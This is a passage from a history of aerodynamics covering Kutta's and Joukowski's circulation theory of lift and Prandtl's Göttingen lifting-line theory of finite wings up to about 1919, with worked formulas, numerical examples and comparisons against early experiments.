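Critics have often complained that the theory simply assumes circulation. The engineer Richard Southwell used the word "theologically" for this in 1930. Taha replies that only one of the infinitely many flows has no circulation, and that choosing it in advance is as arbitrary as keeping one root of a cubic equation and ignoring the others. This is a good answer to the complaint, but it doesn't establish which flow occurs or explain how air that started at rest came to circulate.

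Kutta openly called the circulation an arbitrary constant. For a circular cylinder, he expected a symmetrical flow with no circulation, but he would not have been surprised to see the real flow fluctuate around it.

### From circulation to lift

Once Γ is known, the lift can be calculated without knowing the wing's shape. Prandtl gave a short proof in his report for American readers, which Jones (1979) reprinted in *Classical Aerodynamic Theory*. The proof uses a circle of very large radius R around the wing. At that distance, the circulating part of the flow looks like the flow round a straight vortex, with speed v = Γ/2πR. It carries air upwards in front of the wing and downwards behind.

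Now let θ be the angle round this large circle, measured from the downstream direction. Through a short piece of the circle, of length R dθ, air passes at the rate ρU cos θ R dθ with a downward velocity of v cos θ. Adding up all the pieces gives the downward momentum that the air gains each second, for each metre of span:

ρURv ∫ cos²θ dθ = πρURv = ½ρUΓ

This is half the lift. The other half is pressure. The air crosses the top of the circle slightly faster than the bottom, and since v is small, Bernoulli's relation makes the pressure differ from that of the undisturbed stream by −ρUv sin θ. The vertical part of the resulting force is

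ρURv ∫ sin²θ dθ = ½ρUΓ

Together they give the lift per metre of span:

L = ρUΓ

With a circulation of 10 square metres per second, a speed of 30 metres per second and an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, each metre of span produces 360 newtons of lift. The force is at right angles to the stream, so the drag is zero.

Kutta had proved the same theorem with an energy argument. If the wing moves a little to the right, the energy of the fluid changes as if someone had removed a thin slice of air far to the right and inserted one far to the left. The two slices differ slightly in energy, because the circulation adds to the stream in one and opposes it in the other. That difference must equal the work that the force on the wing does during the move. Repeating the argument for a vertical move gives the other component of the force.

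### The trailing edge

The theorem reduces the problem of lift to finding Γ, which Kutta did by considering the flow at the sharp edges. When an ideal fluid turns round a knife edge, its speed near the edge is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the distance from the edge, so the speed at the edge itself is infinite. The air turns round the trailing edge in this way for every value of Γ except one, at which the streams from above and below leave the edge together at a finite speed. Kutta chose this value to meet what he described as the physical demand that infinite speeds should not occur.

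On a wing with a rounded nose and one sharp edge, requiring the speed at that edge to be finite determines the circulation. A flat plate has two sharp edges, and in general a choice of circulation can remove the infinite speed from only one of them. The mathematics does not determine which one. Reversing every velocity in an ideal flow gives another ideal flow, so a rule for the rear edge would work equally well for the front.

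Kutta therefore could not derive his rule from the equations and had to appeal to something outside them. He favoured the view, in keeping with observation, that a flow is more stable when it leaves the finite-speed edge than when it arrives there. He also found that if he applied his rule to the front edge, friction would generally push a moving plate forwards instead of holding it back, so he rejected those solutions as unusable. His second paper, *Über ebene Zirkulationsströmungen nebst flugtechnischen Anwendungen* (Kutta, 1911), states plainly that fixing the circulation requires a special assumption, such as smooth flow away from a point or corner. Joukowski's wing calculations rest on the same assumption, which a textbook quoted by Taha calls "Joukowsky's hypothesis".

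### From the circle to the plate

Kutta and Joukowski used conformal mapping to find the right circulation Γ for a given shape. A conformal map moves the points of the plane while preserving the angles at which lines cross, except at a few special points. It turns streamlines into streamlines, so the known flow round a circle becomes the flow round another shape. Munk pointed out in *General Theory of Thin Wing Sections* that it does not matter that the flow round the circle never occurs in reality, since it is only a means of calculation.

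The map for a flat plate is short. Kutta took a longer route in 1910 but used this form in 1911, for a circle of radius 1. If one writes the points of the plane as complex numbers, it is

z = ζ + a²/ζ

In ordinary coordinates, it moves a point at distance r and angle θ from the centre to

x = (r + a²/r) cos θ, y = (r − a²/r) sin θ

On the circle, r = a, so y is zero and x runs from −2a to 2a. The circle becomes a flat plate with a chord of 4a, with its upper half as the top of the plate and its lower half as the underside. Far away, a²/r is negligible, so the stream keeps its speed and direction. The circulation also stays the same.

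What changes is the speed near the plate. A short arc a dθ of the circle becomes a piece of plate of length 2a |sin θ| dθ, so the map stretches lengths by a factor of 2|sin θ|. The velocity potential keeps its value at corresponding points, which means that the speed has to be divided by the same factor:

speed on the plate = |q| / 2|sin θ|

At the trailing edge θ is zero, and so is the divisor. The speed there is infinite unless q is zero as well. The Kutta condition therefore requires the air on the circle to come to rest at exactly θ = 0, and the formula for q gives

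Γ = 4πaU sin α

Multiplying by ρU gives the lift per metre of span. Dividing that by ½ρU² and the chord 4a gives

C_L = 2π sin α

At an incidence of 5°, the circulation theory gives a plate a lift coefficient (C_L) of 0.55, about 4.3 times the 0.13 given by Rayleigh's discontinuity theory. The real coefficient for a very long plate is about 0.5. At 30 metres per second, 20 square metres of such a wing would carry about 5,900 newtons according to the circulation theory and 1,400 according to Rayleigh's.

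Both formulas contain 2π sin α, but Rayleigh's coefficient for the force at right angles to the plate divides it by 4 + π sin α. At small angles, the ratio between the two predictions is therefore always slightly more than four. No adjustment for a particular angle could have reconciled them, and a fairly rough experiment on a long plate was enough to choose between them.

Kutta had only rough experiments to test his theory against, and he compared his calculated forces on a plate with Samuel Langley's measurements. A square plate gave less than half of the calculated force. Long plates came closer, with about 54 per cent at 10° and 73 per cent at 5°, which was encouraging because the theory assumed an infinitely long plate. Kutta thought the agreement not altogether bad for so simplified a theory, and added that measurements at small angles were scarce.

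The theory also gives the speed at every point of the plate:

speed = U [cos α + sin α tan(θ/2)]

where θ is positive on the top and negative underneath. At 5°, the air halfway along the chord moves at 1.08U above the plate and 0.91U below. The air leaves the trailing edge at U cos α, slightly slower than the stream. At the leading edge, where θ reaches 180°, the speed is still infinite.

### Suction at the leading edge

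This remaining infinity is connected with a puzzle about drag. Pressure acts at right angles to a surface, so the force on a flat plate should lean backwards with the plate and cause some drag. But the lift theorem allows no drag, so something must pull the plate forwards along its own length.

Kutta found this pull at the leading edge, where an infinite suction acts on an edge of no thickness and produces a finite force. Its coefficient is 2π sin²α, which is less than 0.05 at 5°, but it greatly affects the drag. If a plate loses this suction, the remaining force is at right angles to the plate, so the lift at 5° is only about eleven times the drag, the same ratio as in Rayleigh's theory.

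Kutta next asked how much of the suction a real wing could keep. His example was a curved plate with a chord of 2 metres, in a wind of 10 metres per second at an incidence of about 9½°. The calculated pressure fell impossibly below that of a perfect vacuum, but only within 0.035 millimetres of the edge, and a barely visible rounding of the edge would fix this. A more serious problem was that the air's speed would still change enormously over tiny distances, so even the slight friction of air would destroy most of the suction.

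Kutta's theory left out friction, but he used it to work out where friction would matter, and from this he drew practical advice about the shape of a wing. He concluded that the front of the wing needed a swelling between a sixteenth and an eighth of the chord thick. He thought this was the real purpose of the thick front edges on birds' wings and on those of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The rear edge should be as sharp as possible, to make the flow he had selected as stable as possible.

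### The curved wing and Lilienthal's measurements

In 1902 Kutta studied a wing whose cross-section was a circular arc, in a stream parallel to the chord. This was the easiest case because the arc and the stream are symmetrical, so one value of the circulation Γ removes the infinite speed at both edges.

To get an arc from the same map, one starts with a larger circle, centred above the origin, that still passes through the two points that become the edges. If the arc has height h and chord c, and β is the angle whose tangent is 2h/c, the result is

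C_L = 2π sin(α + β) / cos β

The curvature works like an extra angle of incidence, because the rear of the arc slopes downwards and air that leaves it smoothly must leave in that direction. At zero incidence, an arc of height h and chord c has a lift coefficient of 4πh/c, which is 1.05 when the height is a twelfth of the chord. Prandtl's convenient form of the rule is that, at small curvature, the arc lifts as much as a flat plate tangent to it three-quarters of the way back.

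Lilienthal had tested a surface with exactly this curvature and published his measurements in 1889. He, too, found considerable lift at zero incidence. Kutta recalculated his theoretical values for air at 20°C and compared them with Lilienthal's measurements, in kilograms of lift per square metre at 10 metres per second. The last column gives the ratio between them.

| Incidence | Lilienthal's measurement | Kutta's theory | Measured ÷ theory |
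| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −9° | 0.20 | 0.31 | 65% |
| −3° | 3.25 | 4.26 | 76% |
| 0° | 4.96 | 6.23 | 80% |
| 3° | 7.27 | 8.18 | 89% |
| 6° | 9.08 | 10.11 | 90% |
| 9° | 10.43 | 12.00 | 87% |
| 12° | 11.08 | 13.87 | 80% |
| 15° | 11.52 | 15.70 | 73% |

Kutta put the measured lift at 80 to 90 per cent of the calculated lift for angles below 15°. That is fair between 0° and 12° but generous at negative angles. The best evidence in the comparison is probably the angle at which lift disappears, which was about −9½° in both theory and experiment, though nobody had adjusted the theory to produce it. The discontinuity theory, as Rayleigh and Greenhill had applied it to flat barriers, gave no comparable result for curved wings.

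The calculation also attributed most of the lift to the upper surface. For the arc at 9½°, the air at the middle of the top moves at 1.53 times the speed of the stream, and the air beneath at 0.55 times. The pressure on top is therefore lower than that of the undisturbed stream by 1.3 times ½ρU², while the pressure underneath is higher by 0.7 times ½ρU².

Kutta also tried to account for the drag. Lilienthal's test surface had a sharp front edge, so Kutta assumed that it lost all its leading-edge suction. He subtracted the drag at zero incidence, which he attributed to surface friction, from Lilienthal's measurements and compared the remainder with his theory. At 6° the measured drag was 0.40 kilograms per square metre and the theoretical drag 0.39. At 15° the measured drag was 1.65 and the theoretical drag 2.44. The close match at 6° is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lilienthal's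 surface had ends, and Kutta acknowledged that vortices from the ends of a wing cause drag that he had not tried to calculate.

### Joukowski's profiles and the limits of the theory

In 1910 Joukowski introduced a family of shapes that look like real wings. He used the same map but moved the starting circle again, so that it passed through the point that becomes the trailing edge and enclosed the one that would have become a sharp leading edge. The resulting section has a rounded nose and a single sharp edge at the back. The Kutta condition removes the infinite speed at that edge, so the speed is finite everywhere. Kutta credited these profiles with leading him to a more general method of taking any suitable map and finding the wing shapes it produces.

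Extra thickness changed the lift only slightly. According to Munk, the slope of the lift curve is never less than the plate's 2π per radian of incidence, and is exactly 2π for thin sections of small curvature. Munk thought a designer could learn from the theory how lift depends on incidence, where the force acts, and how the pressure is distributed over the wing. But he wrote that it gave "no indication whatsoever" of a wing's practical value, because it predicted neither the drag nor the true maximum lift.

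In the plate formula, C_L keeps rising with incidence until it reaches 6.3 at 90°, where the whole force is suction along the plate. A real plate held broadside to the wind has a large drag and no lift. Kutta thought the formula useful for flat plates only up to 30° at most, and considered its use at large angles highly dubious. He had noticed that the speed at which air leaves the trailing edge falls as the incidence rises, and he suspected that this made the flow less stable. But he had no way of calculating the angle at which a wing stalls.

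The Kutta condition also depends on a sharp edge. If a section has none, every value of Γ gives finite speeds and the condition does not determine Γ, as Kutta himself said in 1911. No manufactured wing has a perfectly sharp edge, so engineers apply the rule to an idealised version of the wing. Taha puts the loss of lift from a rounded trailing edge at under 10 per cent for many wings, but he cites simulations in which slight rounding reduced the lift of a Joukowski profile by about 30 per cent at 2°. He is among those who have sought a more general rule.

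The theory also took the circulation as already established. In 1911 Kutta interpreted this physically to mean that the wing had shed vortices, the stream had carried them away, and an equal amount of circulation had remained around the wing. His calculation treated this process as complete and the vortices as infinitely far away. He supposed that in a real flow the wing keeps shedding new vortices, which replaces the circulation that friction destroys. He did not calculate how any of this happens, and referred to Prandtl's work on fluids with little friction as the place to start.

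### Betz's test of a Joukowski wing

Langley's plates and Lilienthal's curved surface had ends, so experiments on them could not properly test a theory about infinite span. In 1914 Albert Betz, Prandtl's assistant at Göttingen, carried out an experiment without this defect, which he published in 1915. He chose a Joukowski profile, for which he could calculate the pressure at every point, and built a hollow model from sheet metal. He placed the model in the wind tunnel between side walls as high as the air stream, so air could not escape round the ends.

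Betz measured the pressures on the model at several angles of incidence. To measure the total forces, he separated the middle part of the wing from the outer parts, which he fixed to the walls. The middle part could move slightly on a balance without rubbing. Labyrinth seals (narrow, winding gaps) kept air from leaking through the joints.

Prandtl reported that the measured pressures agreed very satisfactorily with the calculated ones. In the range where the wing worked well, the lift was close to the theoretical value but always somewhat below it. The drag was very small but not zero in that range, and rose noticeably when the incidence was too large or too small. Prandtl attributed both differences from the theory to friction, and thought the agreement was as good as one could expect from a theory that ignores it.

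The experiment tested whether the air round a wing moves like an ideal fluid with some amount of circulation, and whether the Kutta condition gives the correct amount. When Prandtl compared theory and measurement at the same incidence, the real circulation was always slightly smaller than predicted. The Kutta condition was therefore a good approximation that consistently gave a little too much lift. When he compared them at the same circulation, the pressures matched noticeably better. This second comparison took the circulation from experiment, so it can't support the Kutta condition, but it is strong evidence for the rest of the theory.

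## Prandtl's theory of the finite wing at Göttingen, 1907 to 1919

Betz put walls at the ends of his model because air escapes round the tips of a real wing, which reduces its lift and adds drag. Designers already knew that a short, broad wing performs worse than a long, narrow one of the same area. Some lift must be lost near the tips, where the pressures above and below the wing even out, but Prandtl noted that the measured effect was noticeably larger than this could explain. By 1919 he and his assistants at Göttingen had extended the theory of the infinite wing to account for this effect.

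### Technical mechanics comes to the university

Prandtl trained as a mechanical engineer in Munich and in 1901 took a job in a machine factory. *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (Eckert, 2017) describes one of his first tasks there, which was to improve an exhaust system that removed shavings and dust from the workbenches but used too much power. Prandtl traced the waste to joints where the pipes widened and the air came away from the wall. He designed better joints, which the firm patented, and he received a share of the profits for many years. He kept wondering why the air left the wall until he was able to explain it with the boundary layer.

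By 1902 Prandtl was a professor of technical mechanics (Technische Mechanik) in Hanover. This engineering discipline sought calculable models of machines and structures. Its approach to fluids was hydraulics, which the technical colleges taught, while hydrodynamics belonged to theoretical physics. The two subjects had grown far apart. Eckert quotes a hydrodynamics textbook of 1900 whose author admitted that his subject could not solve practical problems, but dismissed most of hydraulics as empirical formulas with a very limited range.

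Felix Klein, a Göttingen mathematician with good connections in industry and politics, wanted to bring technical subjects into the university. In 1904 he recruited Prandtl, who became joint director, with the mathematician Carl Runge, of a new institute for applied mathematics and mechanics. They also ran seminars together, including one on hydrodynamics in the winter of 1907–08. Klein described its purpose as the "connection of theory with practice (observation, experiment, construction)". He had first planned it around ships, at a time when Germany was rapidly expanding its navy.

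Theodore von Kármán, then one of Prandtl's advanced students, spoke at the seminar about the force on a plate held at an angle to the stream. He showed that Newton's method was wrong, but according to Eckert he expressed no reservations about the discontinuity theory. So a year after Joukowski's papers, a student at Göttingen could still present the discontinuity theory, which the British preferred, without criticising it. Bloor's contrast between British work on discontinuous flow and the German reliance on technical mechanics fits the following decade better than this seminar.

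### Fuhrmann's airships

Klein also found a sponsor for a wind tunnel. In 1906 representatives of industry, politics and the military had formed a study group to develop airships, and that December Klein offered it three years of model tests under Prandtl's direction. The testing station opened in 1908 in a small hut on the outskirts of Göttingen.

Georg Fuhrmann, Prandtl's assistant, had to find the airship shape with the least resistance. Prandtl also asked him to compare his measurements with theory, and the calculated and measured pressures agreed closely everywhere except near the tail. Fuhrmann calculated his shapes by imagining a source, a point from which fluid flows out in all directions, placed in a steady stream. The stream sweeps the fluid from the source into a long column with a rounded front, and the air outside flows past this column as it would past a solid body. A sink further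 back, which removes as much fluid as the source supplies, closes the column at the rear. By spreading sources and sinks along a line, Fuhrmann could produce many cigar-shaped bodies for which he already knew the speed of the air at every point.

Fuhrmann compared six models of this kind and found that the size of the gap at the stern depended on their shape. He considered the gap completely understandable, because Prandtl's boundary-layer theory predicted that the flow would separate there. Prandtl had published the idea in 1904, so the explanation was not invented to fit Fuhrmann's results. But the theory predicted only where the gap would appear, and Fuhrmann had to measure its size.

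Prandtl later wrote that the surprisingly good agreement encouraged his group to look for further links between hydrodynamics and aeronautics. The agreement gave them reason to think that ideal-fluid calculations worked for slender bodies and that friction explained the remaining errors.

### A single horseshoe vortex

In a lecture in the summer of 1909, Prandtl described the flow behind a wing as a vortex around the wing and a pair of vortices trailing back from its tips, the same arrangement as Lanchester's. To calculate with it, Prandtl first assumed that the circulation Γ is the same all along the span b. Helmholtz had proved that a vortex cannot end inside an ideal fluid, so at each tip the vortex has to turn and run downstream. Seen from above, it looks like a square-cornered horseshoe. The calculation replaces the solid wing with this vortex.

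The velocity around a vortex follows the same law as the magnetic field around a wire carrying a current. Prandtl pointed out that one could therefore find the velocities near a wing by calculating the magnetic field of such a wire bent into a horseshoe. Each trailing vortex extends in only one direction from the wing, so at the wing it produces half the speed of an infinitely long one, or Γ/4πr at a distance r. Both trailing vortices push the air between them downwards, a motion called downwash.

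The horseshoe vortex worked well at some distance from the wing. In 1911 Prandtl's group used it to calculate the downward slope of the air at an aeroplane's tail, and the result agreed approximately with observation. In 1912 Albert Betz calculated how the two wings of a biplane affect each other. He treated a wing flying close to the ground in a similar way, by imagining its mirror image below the surface. A wing near the ground has less drag for the same lift, and Prandtl thought this was why many early machines with weak engines could fly only just above the ground.

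Prandtl also used the horseshoe vortex to explain how the ground bears the weight of an aeroplane in flight. The circulation slightly raises the air pressure on the ground below. If the height h is large compared with the span, the greatest increase is L/2πh², where L is the lift. An aeroplane weighing 10,000 newtons at a height of 50 metres raises the pressure directly beneath it by only 0.64 newtons per square metre, less than a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. But over the whole ground, the extra pressure adds up to a force of exactly 10,000 newtons.

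At the wing itself the horseshoe fails. If y is the distance from the middle of the wing, the two trailing vortices produce a downwash of

w(y) = (Γ/4π) [1/(b/2 − y) + 1/(b/2 + y)]

The downwash is Γ/πb in the middle of the wing, but it grows without limit towards the tips, where the distance to one of the trailing vortices shrinks to zero. The resulting drag is also infinite. These infinite values come from the false assumption that the full circulation continues up to the tips and then stops.

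### The vortex sheet and the equation for Γ

On a real wing the circulation is greatest near the middle and falls gradually to zero at the tips. Wherever it falls, a vortex of the same strength as the fall has to leave the trailing edge. Instead of two strong vortices, the wing therefore sheds a continuous sheet of weak ones. The piece of wing between η and η + dη sheds a vortex of strength dΓ, which produces its share of the downwash at every other point y. Adding up all the shares gives

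w(y) = (1/4π) ∫ (dΓ/dη) dη / (y − η)

with the integral running from one tip to the other. At η = y the divisor is zero. To deal with this, one leaves out a tiny stretch on each side of the point and lets both stretches shrink equally. The very large contributions from the two sides have opposite signs and cancel.

In this formula, Prandtl treated the vortex sheet as flat and running straight back. A real sheet soon rolls up at its edges, but he ignored this because the nearest part of the sheet has the most effect on the wing. He also treated the wing as a single line across the stream, which is why the result is called lifting-line theory. Such a line, being straight, produces no downwash on itself, so all the downwash comes from the sheet.

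Prandtl then assumed that each narrow slice of the wing behaves like a slice of an infinite wing in the air that actually reaches it. Because of the downwash, this air slopes downwards at an angle of about w/U. The slice therefore works at an effective incidence of

α_e = α − w/U

where α is measured from the angle at which the slice has no lift. A thin slice of chord c has a lift coefficient of 2πα_e, which corresponds to a circulation of πcUα_e. Putting the three formulas together gives the equation for the circulation along the wing:

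Γ(y)/πUc(y) + (1/4πU) ∫ (dΓ/dη) dη / (y − η) = α(y)

For thicker sections Prandtl allowed a slightly different constant in place of π.

The downwash also causes drag. The force on each slice is at right angles to the air that reaches it, so it leans backwards by the angle w/U. A small part of the force then points against the direction of flight, and for the whole wing it adds up to

D_i = ρ ∫ Γ(y) w(y) dy

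A finite wing must have drag whenever it produces lift, even in an ideal fluid, where an infinite wing would have none. Munk named this induced drag, and Prandtl liked the term because the mathematics resembles that of electrical induction.

The equation for Γ is hard to solve because the circulation at each point depends on how the circulation changes along the whole wing. Prandtl had started with the question a designer would ask, which is how a wing's shape and angle determine the distribution of its lift. That question took longer to answer than any of the others. In the meantime he worked backwards, assuming a distribution of lift and calculating the downwash from it. For a long time he could not find a distribution that gave a plausible downwash.

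### The elliptical case

After various attempts, Prandtl tried a circulation that follows half an ellipse, with its largest value Γ₀ in the middle:

Γ(y) = Γ₀ √(1 − (2y/b)²)

Replacing each distance y by an angle θ, with y = −(b/2) cos θ, makes this simply Γ₀ sin θ. The downwash at the point with angle θ₀ is then

w = (Γ₀/2πb) ∫ cos θ dθ / (cos θ − cos θ₀)

with θ running from 0 to π. The fraction cos θ/(cos θ − cos θ₀) equals 1 plus cos θ₀/(cos θ − cos θ₀). The integral of 1 is π, and the integral of the other part is zero if one treats the infinity in the way described above. So the downwash is the same everywhere along the wing:

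w = Γ₀/2b

The area under the half-ellipse gives the lift, L = (π/4)ρUΓ₀b. Eliminating Γ₀ gives the angle by which the downwash tilts the air, and the same angle multiplied by the lift gives the induced drag. In coefficients, with A for the aspect ratio b²/S, the results are

induced angle (in radians) = C_L/πA

induced drag coefficient = C_L²/πA

A wing of 20 square metres with an aspect ratio of 5 has a span of 10 metres. At 30 metres per second and a lift coefficient of 1, it lifts 10,800 newtons. The circulation at mid-span is 38 square metres per second and the downwash is 1.9 metres per second. The induced angle is 0.064 radians, or 3.6°, and the induced drag coefficient is also 0.064, giving an induced drag of about 690 newtons. Raising the aspect ratio to 7 with the same area increases the span to 11.8 metres and reduces the induced angle to 2.6°, the induced drag coefficient to 0.045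 and the induced drag to about 490 newtons.

The formula for induced drag is D_i = L²/(½πρU²b²). It contains the span but not the chord, so a designer can reduce induced drag by making the wing longer, but not by making it narrower at a fixed span. The drag is also inversely proportional to the square of the speed, as Lanchester had found, but he had needed an empirical constant, which Prandtl could calculate from the weight and the span.

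Prandtl offered a simpler picture for students with little mathematics. He imagined a circle whose diameter is the span, and assumed that the wing deflects all the air passing through it downwards at speed 2w and does not affect the rest. The air's momentum then gives the correct lift, and its kinetic energy the correct induced drag. In the example with an aspect ratio of 5, about 2,830 kilograms of air pass through the circle each second and leave it moving downwards at 3.8 metres per second, which gives the lift of 10,800 newtons. In a later paper for American engineers, Munk explained the practical results of wing theory entirely through momentum and kinetic energy. He thought vortices unnecessary and best left to papers for mathematicians and specialists.

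### The test at seven aspect ratios

Induced drag depends only on the lift and the aspect ratio. The rest of the drag, which Prandtl called profile drag, should depend on the shape of the cross-section and its effective incidence. If so, two wings with the same profile and the same lift coefficient should differ only in their induced angle and induced drag. One can therefore calculate how one wing will perform from a test on another:

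C_D1 − C_D2 = (C_L²/π)(1/A₁ − 1/A₂)

α₁ − α₂ = (C_L/π)(1/A₁ − 1/A₂)

Suppose that a model with an aspect ratio of 5 reaches a lift coefficient of 1 at an incidence of 10°, with a drag coefficient of 0.080. Its induced drag coefficient is 0.0637, which leaves 0.0163 for profile drag. The designer can then calculate the drag of a wing with the same profile and an aspect ratio of 7 without building a second model. At the same lift, the induced drag coefficient falls to 0.0455, so the total should be 0.0618. The wing should reach this lift at an incidence of about 9.0°, and its ratio of lift to drag should be about 16, compared with 12.5 for the model.

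Prandtl first compared the theory with experiment in 1913, but the profiles his group had tested were poor, and he could conclude only that the real drag was greater than the induced drag. In 1915, with better profiles, he plotted lift against drag and found that the measured curve ran parallel to the theoretical one wherever the profile worked well, so the difference between them was roughly constant.

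Göttingen then tested seven wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 7 and published the curves in its 1921 volume of results. The curves were widely separated before all the measurements were converted to an aspect ratio of 5. The table gives the calculated induced angle and induced drag for each wing at a lift coefficient of 1, and the result of the conversion.

| Aspect ratio | Induced angle | Induced drag coefficient | Converted measurements |
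| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.2° | 0.318 | clear deviation |
| 2 | 9.1° | 0.159 | some deviation |
| 3 | 6.1° | 0.106 | agreed |
| 4 | 4.6° | 0.080 | agreed |
| 5 | 3.6° | 0.064 | standard of comparison |
| 6 | 3.0° | 0.053 | agreed |
| 7 | 2.6° | 0.045 | agreed |

This is strong evidence for the theory of the trailing vortices. The conversion has no adjustable constant, and between aspect ratios of 3 and 7 it has to remove a difference in drag several times as large as the profile drag of a good wing. Prandtl had expected the theory to fail for the square wing, because it represents the wing as a line. He was surprised that it still worked at an aspect ratio of 3.

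The test is weaker evidence for other parts of the theory. The conversion starts from the measured lift of one wing, so it would work equally well if the Kutta condition gave the wrong circulation. It also takes the profile drag from measurement. An engineer could use the conversion confidently without knowing how the circulation started.

The same calculation helped to correct wind tunnel measurements, because the limited stream of air in a tunnel changes the downwash at the model. Prandtl calculated that when a model's span is half the diameter of the stream, its measured induced drag is about one-eighth too high in a round open jet and about one-eighth too low in a closed tunnel of the same diameter. Two laboratories with different types of tunnel could therefore measure the same model correctly and get different results.

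### Betz's rectangular wing and Munk's minimum

Most wings in use had square corners, and nobody had shown that their lift was distributed elliptically along the span. Betz solved the equation for the circulation Γ for a rectangular wing with the same profile and angle throughout. Writing the circulation as a series turns the equation into infinitely many linear equations with infinitely many unknowns. Betz expanded the unknowns in powers of a quantity that depends on the aspect ratio. He presented the solution in his dissertation of 1919, after what Prandtl called very great efforts.

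Betz's results explain why the formulas for elliptical lift worked so well for other wings. On a very short rectangular wing, the distribution of lift along the span is nearly elliptical. As the wing gets longer, the distribution becomes more even, and the downwash and drag concentrate near the tips. In the limit of an infinite wing, the lift is uniform and there is no drag at any finite distance from the middle. At an aspect ratio of about 6, the induced drag is only about 5 per cent more than with an elliptical distribution.

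In *The Minimum Induced Drag of Aerofoils*, the English version of his Göttingen dissertation, Munk asked which distribution of a given total lift has the least induced drag. He proved that the downwash must be the same at every point of the wing. Suppose a little lift δL is added where the downwash is w and the flight speed is U. The downwash tilts this lift backwards, which adds a drag of δL × w/U. The vortices from the added lift also increase the downwash on the rest of the wing. Any two small pieces of a straight wing cause each other equal drag, so this adds the same amount again, and the total is 2δL × w/U. If the downwash were stronger at one point than at another, moving a little lift from the first point to the second would reduce the drag, so the original distribution could not have been the minimum.

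An elliptical distribution has uniform downwash, so the distribution Prandtl had found while looking for convenient mathematics turned out to be the one with the least induced drag. Moderate changes in the distribution have little effect on the drag near this minimum, which helps to explain why rectangular wings have only slightly more. Munk thought the theorem more useful for calculating the least drag than for choosing a distribution, since one can normally take the minimum as the real induced drag and add an allowance for friction.

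The minimum holds for a given span, but span is not always what limits a designer, because a longer wing also needs a heavier structure. In 1933 Prandtl fixed the total lift and a quantity he called the moment of inertia, left the span free, and looked for the least induced drag. Ożański (2023), in *An improvement to Prandtl’s 1933 model for minimizing induced drag*, added the bending effect of the wing's own weight and found a more efficient solution.

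### Rules for biplanes

Most aeroplanes of the war had two wings, one above the other, and Munk's methods covered them too. He proved that moving the wings forwards or backwards relative to each other does not change the total induced drag, provided that one adjusts their angles to keep the lift of each part the same. With the upper wing well forward, for example, the upper wing has less drag and the lower wing has correspondingly more. Prandtl explained this through energy. In an ideal fluid, all the work done against the drag remains as energy in the moving air behind the aeroplane, and that energy depends on the vortices and not on where along the flight path each began.

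Munk also described any group of wings by the span of a single wing with the same induced drag. For two equal wings separated by a fifth of their span, this equivalent span is about 16 per cent greater than the real one. Such a biplane therefore has about 26 per cent less induced drag than a monoplane of the same span carrying the same weight. Prandtl warned readers not to take this as a general argument for biplanes, because a monoplane with a slightly longer wing does just as well.

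When the Göttingen laboratory tested biplanes whose wings had an elliptical distribution of lift, the results agreed well with the values converted from monoplanes. Ordinary square-cornered wings showed a discrepancy, so the laboratory kept the formula but used an equivalent span found by experiment, which was somewhat smaller than the theoretical one.

The theory also gave results that would have been hard to guess. The middle wing of a triplane should carry less lift than the other two. According to Prandtl's figures, a gap only one-hundredth of the span wide in the middle of a monoplane's wing raises the induced drag by nearly half, because new vortices form at the inner ends of the two halves.

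### Wartime secrecy and publication

Prandtl's laboratory grew much larger because of the war. The war ministry paid for a new wind tunnel, which began operating in March 1917. The tunnel had a motor of about 300 horsepower, ten times as powerful as the old one, and blew air at up to 200 kilometres per hour through a test section two metres across. Prandtl called it the largest and most powerful in the world. He told the German mathematicians' association that he and his students worked almost entirely for the army. Most of the students read scales and plotted results, while a few advanced mathematicians evaluated integrals for hydrodynamic problems.

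Parts of the theory reached print early. Munk traced the first published notice of the minimum drag to a 1914 note by Betz, and some of the formulas for biplanes appeared in the technical reports of the German military's aircraft office. But the full argument circulated only among Prandtl's colleagues and students, even though German industry was already using its results. In May 1918 an aeroplane manufacturer asked why he had received certain results without a reference to a publication. Prandtl replied that he had presented the theory of the monoplane only in lectures and seminars.

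Prandtl published the theory in the proceedings of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences in two parts, in 1918 and 1919. The dissertations of Betz and Munk gave more of the mathematics in 1919. According to Jones, Americans knew almost nothing of this work during the war. The US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics then asked Prandtl for a full account, and he wrote *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*. He said in the preface he was glad to do so because the theories had now "reached a certain conclusion". He wrote for engineers as much as for mathematicians, and asked readers who had not studied hydrodynamics to believe the basic theorems until they had time for a textbook.

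### What Prandtl did with friction

Prandtl defended the ideal fluid most plainly in the American report. He argued that friction forces are small. He added that mathematicians could include friction in only a few very simple cases, so they had to neglect it "unless we wish to do without the mathematical treatment".

Prandtl did not think that this settled the matter, and immediately asked how far the laws of the ideal fluid could be applied. He saw no difficulty in using them away from solid surfaces. Close to surfaces he allowed exceptions, and, following the approach of technical mechanics, he proposed to formulate these so that they agreed as well as possible with experiment. He regarded this step as what made a calculation possible, though a reader who wanted to derive everything from the viscous equations would see it as a gap in the argument.

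Prandtl specified the limits of his theory. It suits slender bodies and fails for blunt ones, behind which vortices form almost at once. It works best for wings that are long compared with their chord and lie straight across the stream. A wing set at a slant needs a theory in which the lift also varies from front to back. Prandtl's group started such calculations during the war but had to leave them unfinished for lack of people. The theory also assumes that the lift is small, but Prandtl found that even the greatest lift of an ordinary wing was small enough.

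Prandtl also used friction to explain how the circulation begins, and like Kutta he supposed that the wing sheds vortices. As the wing starts to move, air rushes round the sharp trailing edge, and a vortex forms there and drifts away. It leaves an equal and opposite circulation around the wing, so the total is still zero, as Kelvin's theorem requires. The wing keeps shedding vortices until the air leaves the trailing edge smoothly, which takes only a short distance of travel. Prandtl described this in words and a sketch, and did not calculate it from the equations of a fluid with friction.

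## British objections and the attempt to solve the viscous equations, 1914 to 1927

Prandtl could describe how a wing's circulation begins but could not calculate it, and the British had noticed this difficulty before the war. In a 1914 essay for Cambridge University's Adams Prize, the Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor argued that "it is useless to confine one's attention to irrotational motion" when studying the forces that fluids exert on moving solids (quoted in Taha, 2024, *Some Historical and Philosophical Perspectives on Mechanics and Fluids*). W. L. Cowley and Hyman Levy, in their textbook *Aeronautics in Theory and Experiment* (1918), likewise blamed the failure of existing theories on the assumption of a perfect fluid. They expected that a theory with friction "will clarify at one stroke the whole problem of aerodynamics".

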